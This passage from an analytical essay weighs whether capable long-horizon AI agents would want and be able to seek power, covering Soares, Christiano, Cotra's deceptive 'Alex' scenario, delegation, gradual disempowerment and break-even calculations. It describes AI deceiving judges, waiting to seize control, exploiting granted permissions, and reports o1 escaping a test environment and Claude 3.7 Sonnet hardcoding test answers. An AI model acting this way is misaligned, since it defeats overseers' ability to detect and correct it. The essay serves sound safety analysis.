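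In the fourth step, Soares defines wanting by behavior, as a matter of degree, and makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves wants checkmate in the same sense.

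Soares also claims, admittedly with less argument, that the system may not pursue what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want things that used to lead to descendants, such as good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. An AI might likewise end up with "a tangled web of correlates" of its training target. If its developers notice and try to switch it off, they would be in its way, and it would be very good at getting past obstacles.

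One reader pointed out that people were looking for contraceptives by about 1850 BCE, the date of an Egyptian medical papyrus that contains recipes for them. An attentive observer could therefore have seen the mismatch between human desires and reproduction thousands of years before humans became powerful. If AI resembles humans in this respect, developers may also get early signs of a mismatch, though they would have to recognise them and know what to do about them.

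Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, summarized the post's main point in a later review. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't doggedly pursue distant goals on their own, while investors are disappointed that no AI can found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos. Both groups are reacting to the same limitation, so fixing it for the investors would take away the other group's reason for relief. Byrnes thought this point was important but not new, and he voted against including the post in a collection of the year's best because it ignored the real counterarguments.

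### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, made the best-known of these counterarguments in the discussion below the post. A system that is good at answering the question "Which action would lead to the most X?" may not want X at all. To find out, one would have to ask it about Y instead. If it finds equally good ways to get Y, it has a general skill at predicting the effects of actions, and the person asking chooses the goal. A system that wanted X would give worse advice about Y whenever the two conflicted.

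Soares's point about the size of plans doesn't answer this. Another commenter asked why people couldn't ask the question again whenever something unexpected happened. The answers would change with the circumstances, and the system as a whole would keep moving toward its goal, but the persistence would come from the person or program repeating the question.

Christiano also objects that the argument trades on two senses of "want". By Soares's definition, language models already wanted things in 2023, because if somebody asked one to achieve something it would suggest ways round the obstacles. The people Soares was answering knew that. They meant that language models have no stable preferences of their own, for instance about their training, that stay the same when the instructions change. Christiano sees a "sleight of hand" in joining two statements:

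- If people use an AI to finish a long task, the whole system wanted to finish it.
- If an AI wants something, it will undermine people's tests and safety measures.

The first claim is true by definition in Soares's sense of "want". The second is plausible only in the other sense, because if people can change what an AI wants by typing a new request, it has no reason to resist the change.

A commenter who broadly agreed with Soares replied that wanting and controllability are separate questions. The post links skill at long tasks to wanting, but does not claim a link to "hidden uncontrollable wanting". It remains open whether people will be able to see and choose what such systems want, for example by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The commenter accepted that a powerful system with visible and adjustable wants would be very safe, and hoped for something of the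 kind.

That rejoinder defends the claim in the post's title but concedes most of the post's alarming conclusion, because a person who tries to shut the system down is "just another wrench" only if the system's target doesn't include doing what that person says. But the commenters on Christiano's side also made their case conditional. One said the agents of 2023 were reassuring because humans had written the instructions and surrounding software that made them pursue goals, and that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning. Developers' use of reinforcement learning since then has brought today's agents closer to the case that worried both sides.

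Christiano also thinks AI could be dangerous, but he ties the danger to general competence and sees nothing special about long tasks. He expects a system that earns high reward in many different situations to pursue reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. If he is right, a system could become dangerous without striking progress on long projects, so a short time horizon would be poor evidence of safety.

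He also asked Soares to name a task that AI would not manage until it wanted things, and suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon. Another reader was willing to bet, giving a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that did at least as well with blinded judges as a random novel from an American bookshop, and expected it to do so without any general drive towards goals. Others noticed that the bet specified the novel precisely but left "without any general drive" undefined. The two sides disagree mainly about this drive, and no one in the discussion had a way to measure it.

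### How far ahead the want reaches

A further objection is that long useful work may not require a long goal horizon. One commenter pointed out that a company can pursue an aim for ten years although most of its employees only want to please their managers this month, and thought agents built from language models could work the same way. When somebody replied that the employees do want something, the commenter agreed, but said it was unclear whether that want has to be long-run, and that for danger "the horizon of want matters a lot".

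The same commenter imagined training an AI for a six-month project. A person rates how promising each hour of the AI's work seems for the project. The AI may then learn to want the rater's approval for that hour. It could still be useful over the six months, because the rater is thinking about the whole project, but an hour leaves little time to gain power and use it. The commenter left open whether such an AI would perform worse than one rewarded for the final result, and noted that rewarding final results is expensive when each one takes so long to arrive.

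Soares's argument doesn't rule this out. It shows that something has to keep track of the distant target, but the rater could do that. Whether a system trained this way would limit its goals to the hour is a separate question.

The argument is also weaker for some kinds of long work. One reader accepted it for plans that events keep disrupting but doubted it for designs, since an AI that designs a rocket doesn't have to respond to events at the launch site. One reply to a similar doubt was that a system able to design a fusion power plant must foresee what could go wrong and revise its ideas accordingly, so its thinking may be much like an agent's even though it never acts. Whether the system wants things in the behaviorist sense would then depend on how people connect it to the world, and would be a poor guide to what it could do if they connected it differently.

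### The parts of a long project

Christiano's objection and the one about horizons concern what an agent is trying to do, not what it could do if it tried. A simpler argument about its abilities is that long projects and attempts to gain power consist largely of the same parts.

Imagine an agent that runs a two-year trial of a new drug.

| What the agent has to do | In the drug trial | In a bid for power |
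|---|---|---|
| Predict and persuade people | Convince hospitals and an ethics board | Win over helpers, and foresee what opponents will do |
| Recover from setbacks | Replace a supplier that goes bankrupt | Replace a computer that its opponents shut down |
| Acquire means | Raise more money when costs run over | Gather money, computers and access |
| Work with little direction | Decide which problems need attention first | Do the same, with nobody to ask |

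An agent that can do everything in the middle column has much of what it would need for the right-hand one. This directly challenges the claim that useful work takes a different kind of planning. The argument is strongest on length, the first of the features that are supposed to set a takeover apart. It is less clear on opponents. The ethics board may say no, but it isn't trying to outwit the agent, and the trial gives the agent no practice at concealment. Some useful work does involve opponents, though, and Carlsmith's list of things people want AI for includes business, military and political strategy. The argument is weakest on mistakes, since the agent can survive quite a few bad decisions during the trial.

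Soares thinks developers would find it very hard to leave out skill at deception in particular. They might train an AI to avoid deceptive ideas, but whether a lie would help the AI is a fact about the world, as *Truth and advantage* puts it, and an AI brilliant enough to save the world must be very good at inferring useful facts from faint hints. Soares believes that stopping such an AI from using an advantage it knows about is hard for much the same reason as stopping it from noticing a relevant truth.

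A good auditor has to know many ways to hide a theft, but most auditors don't steal. Similarly, the argument that long useful work brings dangerous abilities with it makes it likely that a very capable agent would know how to deceive, but whether it would deceive anyone depends on what else it cares about.

One can also ask how much an agent's record at ordinary work reveals about how it would fare against people who are trying to stop it. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post suggested a way to make this precise. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, then obstacles that defeat it can turn up in at most

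1 − *p*

of those attempts. Suppose the agent completes 95% of its drug trials. The obstacles it can't overcome then occur in no more than 5% of them. If somebody seriously tries to shut the agent down in only one trial in a thousand, it could lose to them every time and its record would hardly change. A high success rate therefore proves skill against common obstacles and tells us almost nothing directly about rare ones.

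Soares would probably point to the phrase "robust generalist wrench-remover". An agent that has learned a general method for dealing with surprises, rather than a long list of remedies, may be able to use that method on new surprises, including ones caused by people. Only experiments can settle whether skills generalise this way.

The chess program shows that a system can be general within one domain and have no ability outside it. It can get past any obstacle that a legal move creates, but like AlphaGo it models only the game, so it does nothing if the opponent tips over the board. Agents built on language models lack this protective limit because they were trained on a great deal of text about people, computers and what happens when someone switches a computer off. Carlsmith made the same point in 2021, arguing that a system trained on huge amounts of internet text is hard to keep ignorant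 of its own situation.

### Cotra's imaginary scientist

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), describes how one training process could make a model both a useful worker and a dangerous planner. An imaginary company called Magma wants to automate research, so it trains a single model, Alex, first to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on varied tasks, including mathematics puzzles, programming, strategy games and business advice. The rewards come partly from human judges and partly from automatic measures such as game scores.

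Cotra makes three simplifying assumptions: Magma pushes ahead to the most powerful model it can build, the training method keeps working as the models and tasks grow, and Magma deals with everyday misbehaviour but takes no special precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not. Cotra doesn't claim that the first and third are true, and chose them to show what precautions would have to prevent.

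Magma would include tasks that call for long-range planning and unexpected solutions, because research needs both. It would also want Alex to understand people, since much of Alex's work is helping them. And it would want Alex to understand how developers train AI models, since improving that training is among the most profitable research Alex could do. Alex could use this knowledge to work out how it is trained and what its judges like to see. Cotra argues that the same abilities make Alex productive and let it appear safe. Magma could try to censor the information, but Cotra thinks Alex would still find plenty of clues, and that censorship thorough enough to work would destroy much of Alex's economic value.

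Cotra calls the resulting behaviour "playing the training game". Human judges make mistakes, so honesty doesn't always earn the highest reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, Alex would have scored better by keeping quiet. Magma can hire more careful judges and punish the lies it catches, but that also rewards Alex for learning which lies these judges will miss.

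The harm is limited while Alex is in Magma's laboratory. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands of copies to work, research speeds up, and people can no longer follow the details, so they reward Alex according to rough measures such as whether profits are rising. At some point the copies together have a good enough chance of seizing control of their own rewards that trying has a higher expected reward than continuing to please people. This is Carlsmith's comparison of an attempt with the best alternative, with value measured as reward. If Alex tries too early and fails, Magma punishes the attempt, which may only teach Alex to be more patient.

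Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalising well in all this, since it learned to get high rewards by creative planning and would keep doing so in new circumstances. Unlike many other faults, this one therefore can't be expected to disappear as models get better at applying what they have learned.

The story supports the claim about ability less than it may seem to. Cotra argues that research needs planning and an understanding of people, but she assumes from the start, as part of the second assumption, that the copies of Alex could together defeat humanity. The essay therefore contains little evidence against the view that a brilliant research model might still be bad at fighting a determined opponent. It does explain how an agent with that ability could hide it, and why ordinary safety training might not reveal the problem.

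The story also depends on Alex being one general model. Cotra actually expects slower progress, with more specialised models dividing the work, and thinks the main conclusions would still hold. That is less certain for the conclusions about planning. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that many narrow systems could share the planning, so that none could plan well outside its own field. Cotra mentions this possibility but doesn't expect the training method in the story to produce it.

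### From Alzheimer's disease to ageing

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented these arguments to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, uses "want" in the same behavioural sense.

Another part of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, applies the argument to medicine. Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI could "possibly" cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist, make its own plans and set up its own experiments, because a simple drug might be enough and AI might have better intuitions about drugs than people have. They think cancer is more likely to need an AI with a deep understanding of human biology, but find it hard to be sure. Ageing is the only one of the three for which they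 say with some confidence that an AI would have to be dogged, strategic and goal-oriented.

With these hedges, the claim is more modest than the book's title. They imply that much valuable medical work may not need the dangerous kind of planning, and that the need grows with the difficulty of the goal. Barak and Edelman might reply that people can test even a treatment for ageing on its merits. That is true, but it doesn't settle how the AI has to plan to develop the treatment. Doctors can test a finished drug without being able to judge the fifteen years of decisions that led to it.

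Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why training might produce drives that nobody asked for. A drive can spread because it helps achieve what selection favours, even if the drive aims at something else. The human desire for good meals spread this way. Similarly, an AI might do better in training because it had come to persistently pursue something that only tends to go with reward.

They concede that some people give up at the first difficulty, but say that humanity's large achievements come from "tenacious individuals and institutions". Including institutions helps their opponents, because an institution can persist for a century while its members come and go, most of them with shorter-term aims. A system could likewise have the tenacity that large achievements need without any single part having a distant goal.

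*Aren't AIs just tools?*, also from the supplement, points to METR's measurements and says that the longer a task is, the more initiative an AI must take. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a task can be long in METR's sense and still need little looking ahead, like the month-long translation of the accounting program. The trend in time horizons is evidence that agents recover from more setbacks, and weaker evidence that they look further ahead.

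The supplement also gives examples of initiative. OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, though nobody had trained it to hack. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made programs pass their tests by writing in the expected answers, and users reported that it hid this in other files. The second case fits Soares's claim that an AI may pursue something other than what people intended. But passing the tests is a goal very close to the job and ends when the job does, so it is very different from a goal of gaining control over anything.

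### Ability without the motive

Soares describes a correlation in his title, but in the post he says that AI which succeeded at long tasks without more wants would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise". The correlation is easy to accept, partly because the definition of wanting guarantees much of it. The stronger claim is false unless a whole system can count as wanting something that none of its parts wants. Carlsmith's four-part chief executive pursues a distant aim although none of its parts has one, and so does a firm whose employees think no further than the end of the month. One can say that the firm itself wants the aim, but some of its parts may be people, who can refuse to continue.

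The argument about ability is stronger. It's hard to see how developers could teach an agent to predict people, persuade them and recover from setbacks only for approved purposes. An agent that could run the drug trial alone would have most of the abilities needed for a bid for power, though it might be poor at concealment or fail against a capable opponent. "Useful but unable to take over" is therefore an unreliable description of very capable general agents. The argument doesn't apply to narrow systems or to teams in which people still make the strategic decisions.

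Showing that an agent would want to use this dangerous ability against people requires a further argument. Byrnes lists three ways to avoid this. The agent might also want to be honest and helpful, strongly enough that this desire wins when it conflicts with the agent's long-term goals, as happens with many humans. Developers might design those goals so that betrayal never appeals to the agent, which Byrnes thinks is sound in principle but doubts will work in practice. Or people might decide not to build agents that pursue distant goals on their own, despite the commercial pressure.

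Drexler goes further and denies that we should expect the motive by default. He argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that AI systems apply intelligence to a task when somebody gives them one. Training selects them for doing tasks well, whereas evolution selected animals for staying alive, so he sees no reason for them to have an animal's drive to survive and gather resources. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to resemble an animal, but it is less effective against instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume a drive to survive. An agent that cares only about its drug trial still has some reason to avoid being switched off before the trial is over, though Drexler's point suggests that this reason would end when the trial does.

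Cotra thinks Alex might simply want to help people, and that this is more likely than some random goal because helpfulness would have earned rewards early on. But a benevolent Alex would still have had to deceive its judges whenever that earned more reward, or training would have pushed it to change. By the end it would behave in the laboratory just like an Alex with quite different aims, so Magma couldn't tell from its good behaviour which one it had. This is a strong argument against relying on such tests, but it doesn't show that the bad aims are more probable. That depends on what sort of goals training tends to produce, which Cotra admits is a matter of judgement.

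The motive to seek power could also come from people rather than from an agent's own goals. Christiano's system is reassuring because it finds good strategies for whatever people ask of it, but some people will ask for power. One commenter on Soares's post expected that anyone willing to train a personal agent to pursue goals harder would gain large, visible advantages, and that others would copy them. The agents would share their owners' goals only roughly, and many owners would ask them to build a more powerful agent, since one is useful for most purposes.

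## The case that gaining power need not take a long plan

Some writers doubt that seizing power has to take a long plan. In their view, the length of the plan depends on how much power an agent already holds and how quickly people notice and respond when it takes more. An agent might need a long plan while it is in a laboratory but not three years later, when it runs much of a company.

AI could gain power without a long plan in four ways. People may hand over most of the power in the ordinary course of business. An agent may take opportunities one by one, each of which benefits it immediately. Many copies of an AI may work in parallel and so need little time. Or people may stop taking part in important decisions even though no agent is trying to exclude them.

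### Power that comes with the job

Christiano thinks an AI catastrophe will probably not look like the usual picture, in which a malicious system takes its makers by surprise. In *What failure looks like* (2019), systems that seek influence begin "by making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible". They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice, so people consult them more. This takes no scheme, since a system with no interest in influence would do the same. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company runs off with the money, and people deal with it. But eventually people depend on automated systems so much that they could not recover if many failed together. The influence-seeking systems change their behaviour only then, because they now have more to gain from the aftermath of such a failure than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano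 expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected something similar in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He thought that, by default, people will do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful because it is profitable. If so, people would do the slowest part of a takeover themselves by gathering the computers, money and positions of trust.

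This leads to what Carlsmith calls a "global vulnerability condition", in which humanity keeps its power only because people succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, or because the systems choose not to seek power. He thinks people may well avoid building a single system that could easily take over alone, but that the weaker kinds of vulnerability seem much harder to avoid, because the obvious way to restrain one powerful system is to rely on other AI systems. Delegation also strengthens an agent's motive to seek power, because an agent with less left to do is more likely to succeed.

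### The same agent in two jobs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the processes it works with are, what it has access to, and what it has permission to do. All three can change while the system itself stays the same.

Suppose a firm runs one copy of an agent in a sandbox, a test environment with no connection to anything else, and gives a second copy standing authority over the firm's payments and servers. The second copy would likely need fewer steps to gain control of money and computers that the firm can't simply take back.

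| What the agent needs | Copy in the sandbox | Copy with standing authority |
|---|---|---|
| A way to act outside the test environment | Has to gain it | Has it already |
| Access to the firm's servers | Has to gain it | Has it already |
| Authority to spend the firm's money | Has to gain it | Has it already |
| Resources beyond the firm's reach | Has to gain them | Has to gain them |
| Enough time before anyone reacts | Has to gain it | Has to gain it, but routine work gives it cover |

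The sandboxed copy has five things to achieve, and the other has two. In general, if control takes *k* separate gains and people have already granted *d* of them, the agent must plan for the remaining

*k* − *d*

Both copies are equally good at planning. If the agent can reliably plan only two moves ahead, the copy in the sandbox poses little danger, but the copy in the payments office may pose a real one. The steps the second copy can skip are also the easiest to notice. A security team would treat a break-out from the sandbox as an emergency, but the second copy got the same access when a manager signed a form.

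The count is crude, because steps differ in difficulty. Getting resources beyond the firm's reach might be harder than the first three steps together. An agent that has beaten one firm is also still far from beating everybody, because the firm's bank can freeze accounts and a court can order a data centre to switch machines off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a more crucial one, and that they can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence. Beating everybody else becomes easier only if many firms, and the banks and courts too, have delegated in the same way.

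The firm can also lengthen the plan again by requiring a person to approve every large payment, since the agent must then get past that person. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), like Narayanan and Kapoor, favours giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which amounts to keeping *d* small. But such limits take money and time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that competition may push firms to loosen them.

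The main reply to the argument from delegation is that people can reverse small gains before they add up to control. A firm whose staff still know how to run payments by hand can take the agent's authority away in an afternoon. Christiano accepts that people will be able to correct such problems "for a while". After ten years, though, the people who knew the old system have retired, and switching the agent off would mean paying nobody for a month, even though the agent did nothing to bring this about. So the reply gets weaker each year unless a firm pays to keep the ability to work without the agent.

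### Opportunities taken one at a time

An agent with a short planning horizon can still gain power if each step towards it looks attractive on its own. Such steps often do look attractive, because more money, more computers and wider permissions tend to help with the agent's current task. An agent that asks for a little more access whenever a job gets stuck could have a great deal of access within a year, without the agent or anyone else having planned it.

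Christiano compares influence-seeking AI to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Bacteria are everywhere without having a strategy, because the ones that spread are the ones still around. Training could favour influence-seeking in a similar way, since a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, and training keeps whatever performs well.

Some experimental evidence suggests that opportunity matters more than ambition. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents did legitimate jobs while the experimenters varied how hard they pressed the agents to reach the goal, whether they had weakened the rules, and whether the agents could carry out an unsafe action. Combining weak rules with an available unsafe action raised the rate at which agents went out of control from 0% to 55%. Pressure to reach the goal made this only somewhat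 worse. In further tests on ten other kinds of work, the unsafe action became available only when an agent was well into the normal procedure, so the agents had no need to plan the misbehaviour at the outset. They could also always have finished the job properly. But these failures were things like exceeding an authorisation or committing to something irreversible, and an agent that oversteps once isn't yet accumulating power.

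Opportunism also takes more judgement than it seems to. The systems in Christiano's story behave well until people can no longer recover. A system needs roughly what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness to recognise that moment, and it must care about something beyond its current job to wait for it. A system that took whatever benefited it immediately would probably act too early, when people could still stop it and learn from the attempt. Defenders of the premise can therefore argue that opportunistic systems will be caught unless they wait, and that waiting for the right moment is a form of planning.

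This is a good objection, but selection can partly replace deliberate waiting. If people remove every system that misbehaves visibly, the systems that remain are those whose misbehaviour is hard to see or comes late, whether or not they understood the advantage of this. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. Still, such selection needs many systems and many rounds of removal, and it doesn't make any particular agent good at choosing when to act.

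### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described three historical cases in which a small force quickly gained enormous power.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He meant to conquer an empire of several million people but knew very little about it. He took the emperor hostage and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, then fought his way out of the capital with heavy losses. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, and won. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised to come in peace, and seized the emperor at their meeting. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers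 and against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions with only modest advantages in technology and cunning, even if it has little information and quarrels with its own side. Because Cortés and Pizarro depended heavily on local allies, Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans in which one side has AI advisers, and the advisers turn out to be in charge afterward.

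These precedents are weaker evidence than they look that power can be gained without a long plan. Kokotajlo credits the conquerors with improvising, but also with "long-term plans that worked despite being breathtakingly ambitious". Afonso helped to draw up the scheme for the ports in 1506 and spent seven years on it. Cortés is a better example of improvisation, since he can hardly have planned for an army sent by his own superiors. He had a goal horizon of years, but his planning horizon must often have been a few weeks. His case suggests that a conqueror can succeed without a detailed long plan, though he may still need a lasting aim.

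Matthew Barnett, a reader, replied that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease, citing the historians Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann and the geographer Jared Diamond. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer African states with similar technology until the late nineteenth century, and attributed this to the Africans' immunity to the same diseases.

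Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a plague that killed 90% of the population would only have changed odds of 10,000 to 1 into a still astonishing 1,000 to 1. Barnett thought this arithmetic was wrong, because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command and may hardly be a society any more. He also noted that Afonso mostly took trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had captured the emperor and allied with the city of Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the Aztecs. For a time Kokotajlo qualified his claim by saying that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he knew much more about the subject and that his overall opinion was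 the same.

Another problem is that stories in which a few clever Spaniards outwit credulous locals come partly from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, observes that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they conquered. The local allies resented Aztec rule and may have thought they were using Cortés.

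If smallpox was the main reason the Spaniards won, they needed even less of a plan than Kokotajlo believes, but they also owed their success to luck. An AI agent that relied on similar luck would have to wait for it, as Christiano's systems wait for a crisis, and might wait forever. Another difference is that the Aztecs had no reason to expect Cortés, whereas people have been writing about AI takeovers for decades.

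### Many copies and the calendar

A plan can also be short in the sense of taking little time. Using cost estimates by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trains the first AI system with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In his view, the copies could be dangerous without being cleverer than people if they worked together and kept adding to their numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects fewer copies, in the millions, but with each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the lower speed, a million of them would do in one day what would take one person about 27,000 years.

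Running parallel copies saves time only on work that the copies can divide. If a plan has twenty steps, and at each one the agent must wait two days for a bank, a supplier or a government to respond, the plan takes at least forty days however many copies run. Amodei makes a similar point about how long the physical world takes to respond. Something also still has to work out what the twenty steps are. So parallel copies are a good answer to the objection that a takeover is unlikely because it would take years, but not to the objection that it requires foresight.

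Karnofsky's own sketch of how the copies might win involves a rather long plan. They recruit human allies, obtain property and servers that nobody can shut down, and build up military equipment. Most of them behave well and wait until they have a good chance of winning, much as people do before a revolution. Karnofsky asks the reader to assume that the copies coordinate, but Carlsmith gives reasons why they might not. People can monitor the messages between copies, and each copy may want power for itself rather than for the others.

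Carlsmith also describes how several systems could do the damage without working together or sharing a plan. One company's system stops obeying people, and they turn for help to another company's system. That system then stops taking instructions too, for separate reasons, which leaves people without the use of either.

### Displacement that nobody intends

The last possibility needs no ambitious agent. Kulveit and colleagues called it "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they expect it to happen. In the economy, AI takes over jobs and then decisions about how to run firms. AI also produces more and more of the culture, and may exploit people's weaknesses. A state run by AI may be effective but leave citizens no real part in governing it. These changes reinforce one another. For instance, a government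 that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen when they complain about losing it.

People may lose influence before fully autonomous agents compete with them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they may win even when their output is further from what people value.

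The first half of Christiano's essay describes a related process. AI helps people pursue measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, much more than it helps them pursue the goals they care about, such as less crime. An automated police force might then suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. People notice and improve the measures, until the system becomes so complicated that they need AI to improve the measures too. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. None of the systems needs to plan beyond its own job.

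Tom Davidson, who researches AI and the concentration of power, doubts that this would disempower everybody. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that even if people no longer earn wages, some of them will still own the capital and receive its income, so the likely result is extreme inequality of power among people. He also finds it hard to see how a few dozen political leaders and company heads, advised by truthful AI, would fail to notice or prevent their own loss of control. He guesses that if developers have solved alignment, so that AI systems do what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

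Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, and Jedlička thinks they would. In the scenarios Jedlička criticises, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance, which could stop the trend or reverse it. This is a serious gap in the scenarios, but people can only resist if they notice what they are losing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses of control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the argument for a gradual loss of control. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, and people in it adopt beliefs that excuse their use of slightly misaligned AI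 and stop wanting to hear the truth about it. He found this more convincing than he had expected.

One can also reply that displacement is a different danger from power-seeking. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class it as a "systemic" risk, which doesn't require any single AI system to behave badly, and treat misalignment separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and the work of many agents. They are right to separate the two dangers, because the remedies differ. Making an agent worse at long plans doesn't help a town whose employers have all replaced their staff. Separating them also means that displacement isn't a counterexample to the premise that *seizing* power takes a long plan, since nobody seizes power in that scenario. Even if Thorstad's objection is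 correct and few agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, that wouldn't protect people from displacement.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) puts less weight on the distinction. If drift and a single determined agent can both leave people with authority in name only, people should worry about that outcome whatever causes it. But it matters whether the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and having no realistic way to get it back. Displacement could easily cause people to lose influence, but they are less likely to be left with no way to regain it if no one is trying to keep them out.

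The two dangers can also combine, because displacement raises *d* for every agent that takes over the work. Christiano imagines military leaders whose automated forces ignore an order, and whose response has to go through the same systems. An agent that wanted power in such a world would need very little further planning.

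## When a short horizon removes the reason to seek power

An agent that could gain power in two moves may still have no reason to make them. Money, computers and access are useful for what they later produce. If an agent doesn't care about anything that happens after Friday, computers it gains on Saturday are worthless to it, and computers it gains on Thursday are useful for only a day. Gaining power is worthwhile to the agent only if the benefits that arrive before it stops caring outweigh what it gives up to gain that power.

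The following calculation is an illustration with made-up numbers. An agent has *H* days in which to produce as much of something as it can. If it starts work at once, it makes one unit a day and ends with *H* units. It could instead spend the first *s* days gaining means, such as extra computers, that multiply its daily output by *m*. With probability *d*, people catch the agent doing this and it produces nothing. On average the detour pays when

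(1 − *d*) × *m* × (*H* − *s*) > *H*

This is Carlsmith's comparison of an attempt with the best alternative, where failure is worth nothing and ordinary work is worth *H*. If *k* stands for (1 − *d*) × *m*, the agent breaks even at

*H* = *s* × *k* / (*k* − 1)

If *k* is 1 or less, the detour never pays.

| Days spent gaining means (*s*) | Multiplier (*m*) | Risk of getting caught (*d*) | *k* | Break-even horizon |
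|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 22.5 days |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.5 days |

The break-even horizon is never shorter than *s*, however large the multiplier, because an agent can't profit from means it doesn't have yet. A short horizon can therefore remove the reason to seek power even when the potential gain is enormous and there is no risk of getting caught. A high enough risk of getting caught can also remove it at any horizon, as in the second row. That risk is a less reliable protection than it looks, because an agent with years ahead of it could use its first gains to make further ones, so *m* would grow with *H*.

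The break-even horizon is also proportional to *s*. An agent that works ten times faster than the one in the first row, with the same goal and opponents, breaks even after 2.25 days. Delegation has a similar effect. The copy with standing authority over a firm's payments already has most of the means when it starts, so its *s* is smaller, and its *d* probably is too.

Many jobs don't reward endless output. Suppose an agent only has to make an accounting program pass its tests, and has a 95% chance of doing so with the resources it already has. Even if extra computers made success certain, getting them would be worthwhile only if the risk of getting caught were below 5%. An agent that will almost certainly achieve a modest goal has little to gain from power, however much time it has.

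### What the discount factor changes

Researchers in reinforcement learning often use a discount factor instead of a deadline. This is a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), by which a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. If a step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward thirty days away counts for about 4% of the same reward today. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about 74%. Suppose the agent in the example works forever but discounts its output like this. The detour then pays when

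*k* × γ^*s* > 1

γ has to be above about 0.943 in the first row of the table and above about 0.851 in the third. In the second row, no γ below 1 is high enough.

This calculation assumes a particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask how many possible goals make seeking power an agent's best strategy. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses actions to collect as much discounted reward as possible. They then compare how often different actions are optimal as the reward function varies.

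Their main example has a starting point with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Each of the other two leads to a room that the agent also can't leave, but it can move between the room's two states. The agent can stay in either state of the right-hand room indefinitely, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and has to leave the other each time it enters.

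Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state *x* as

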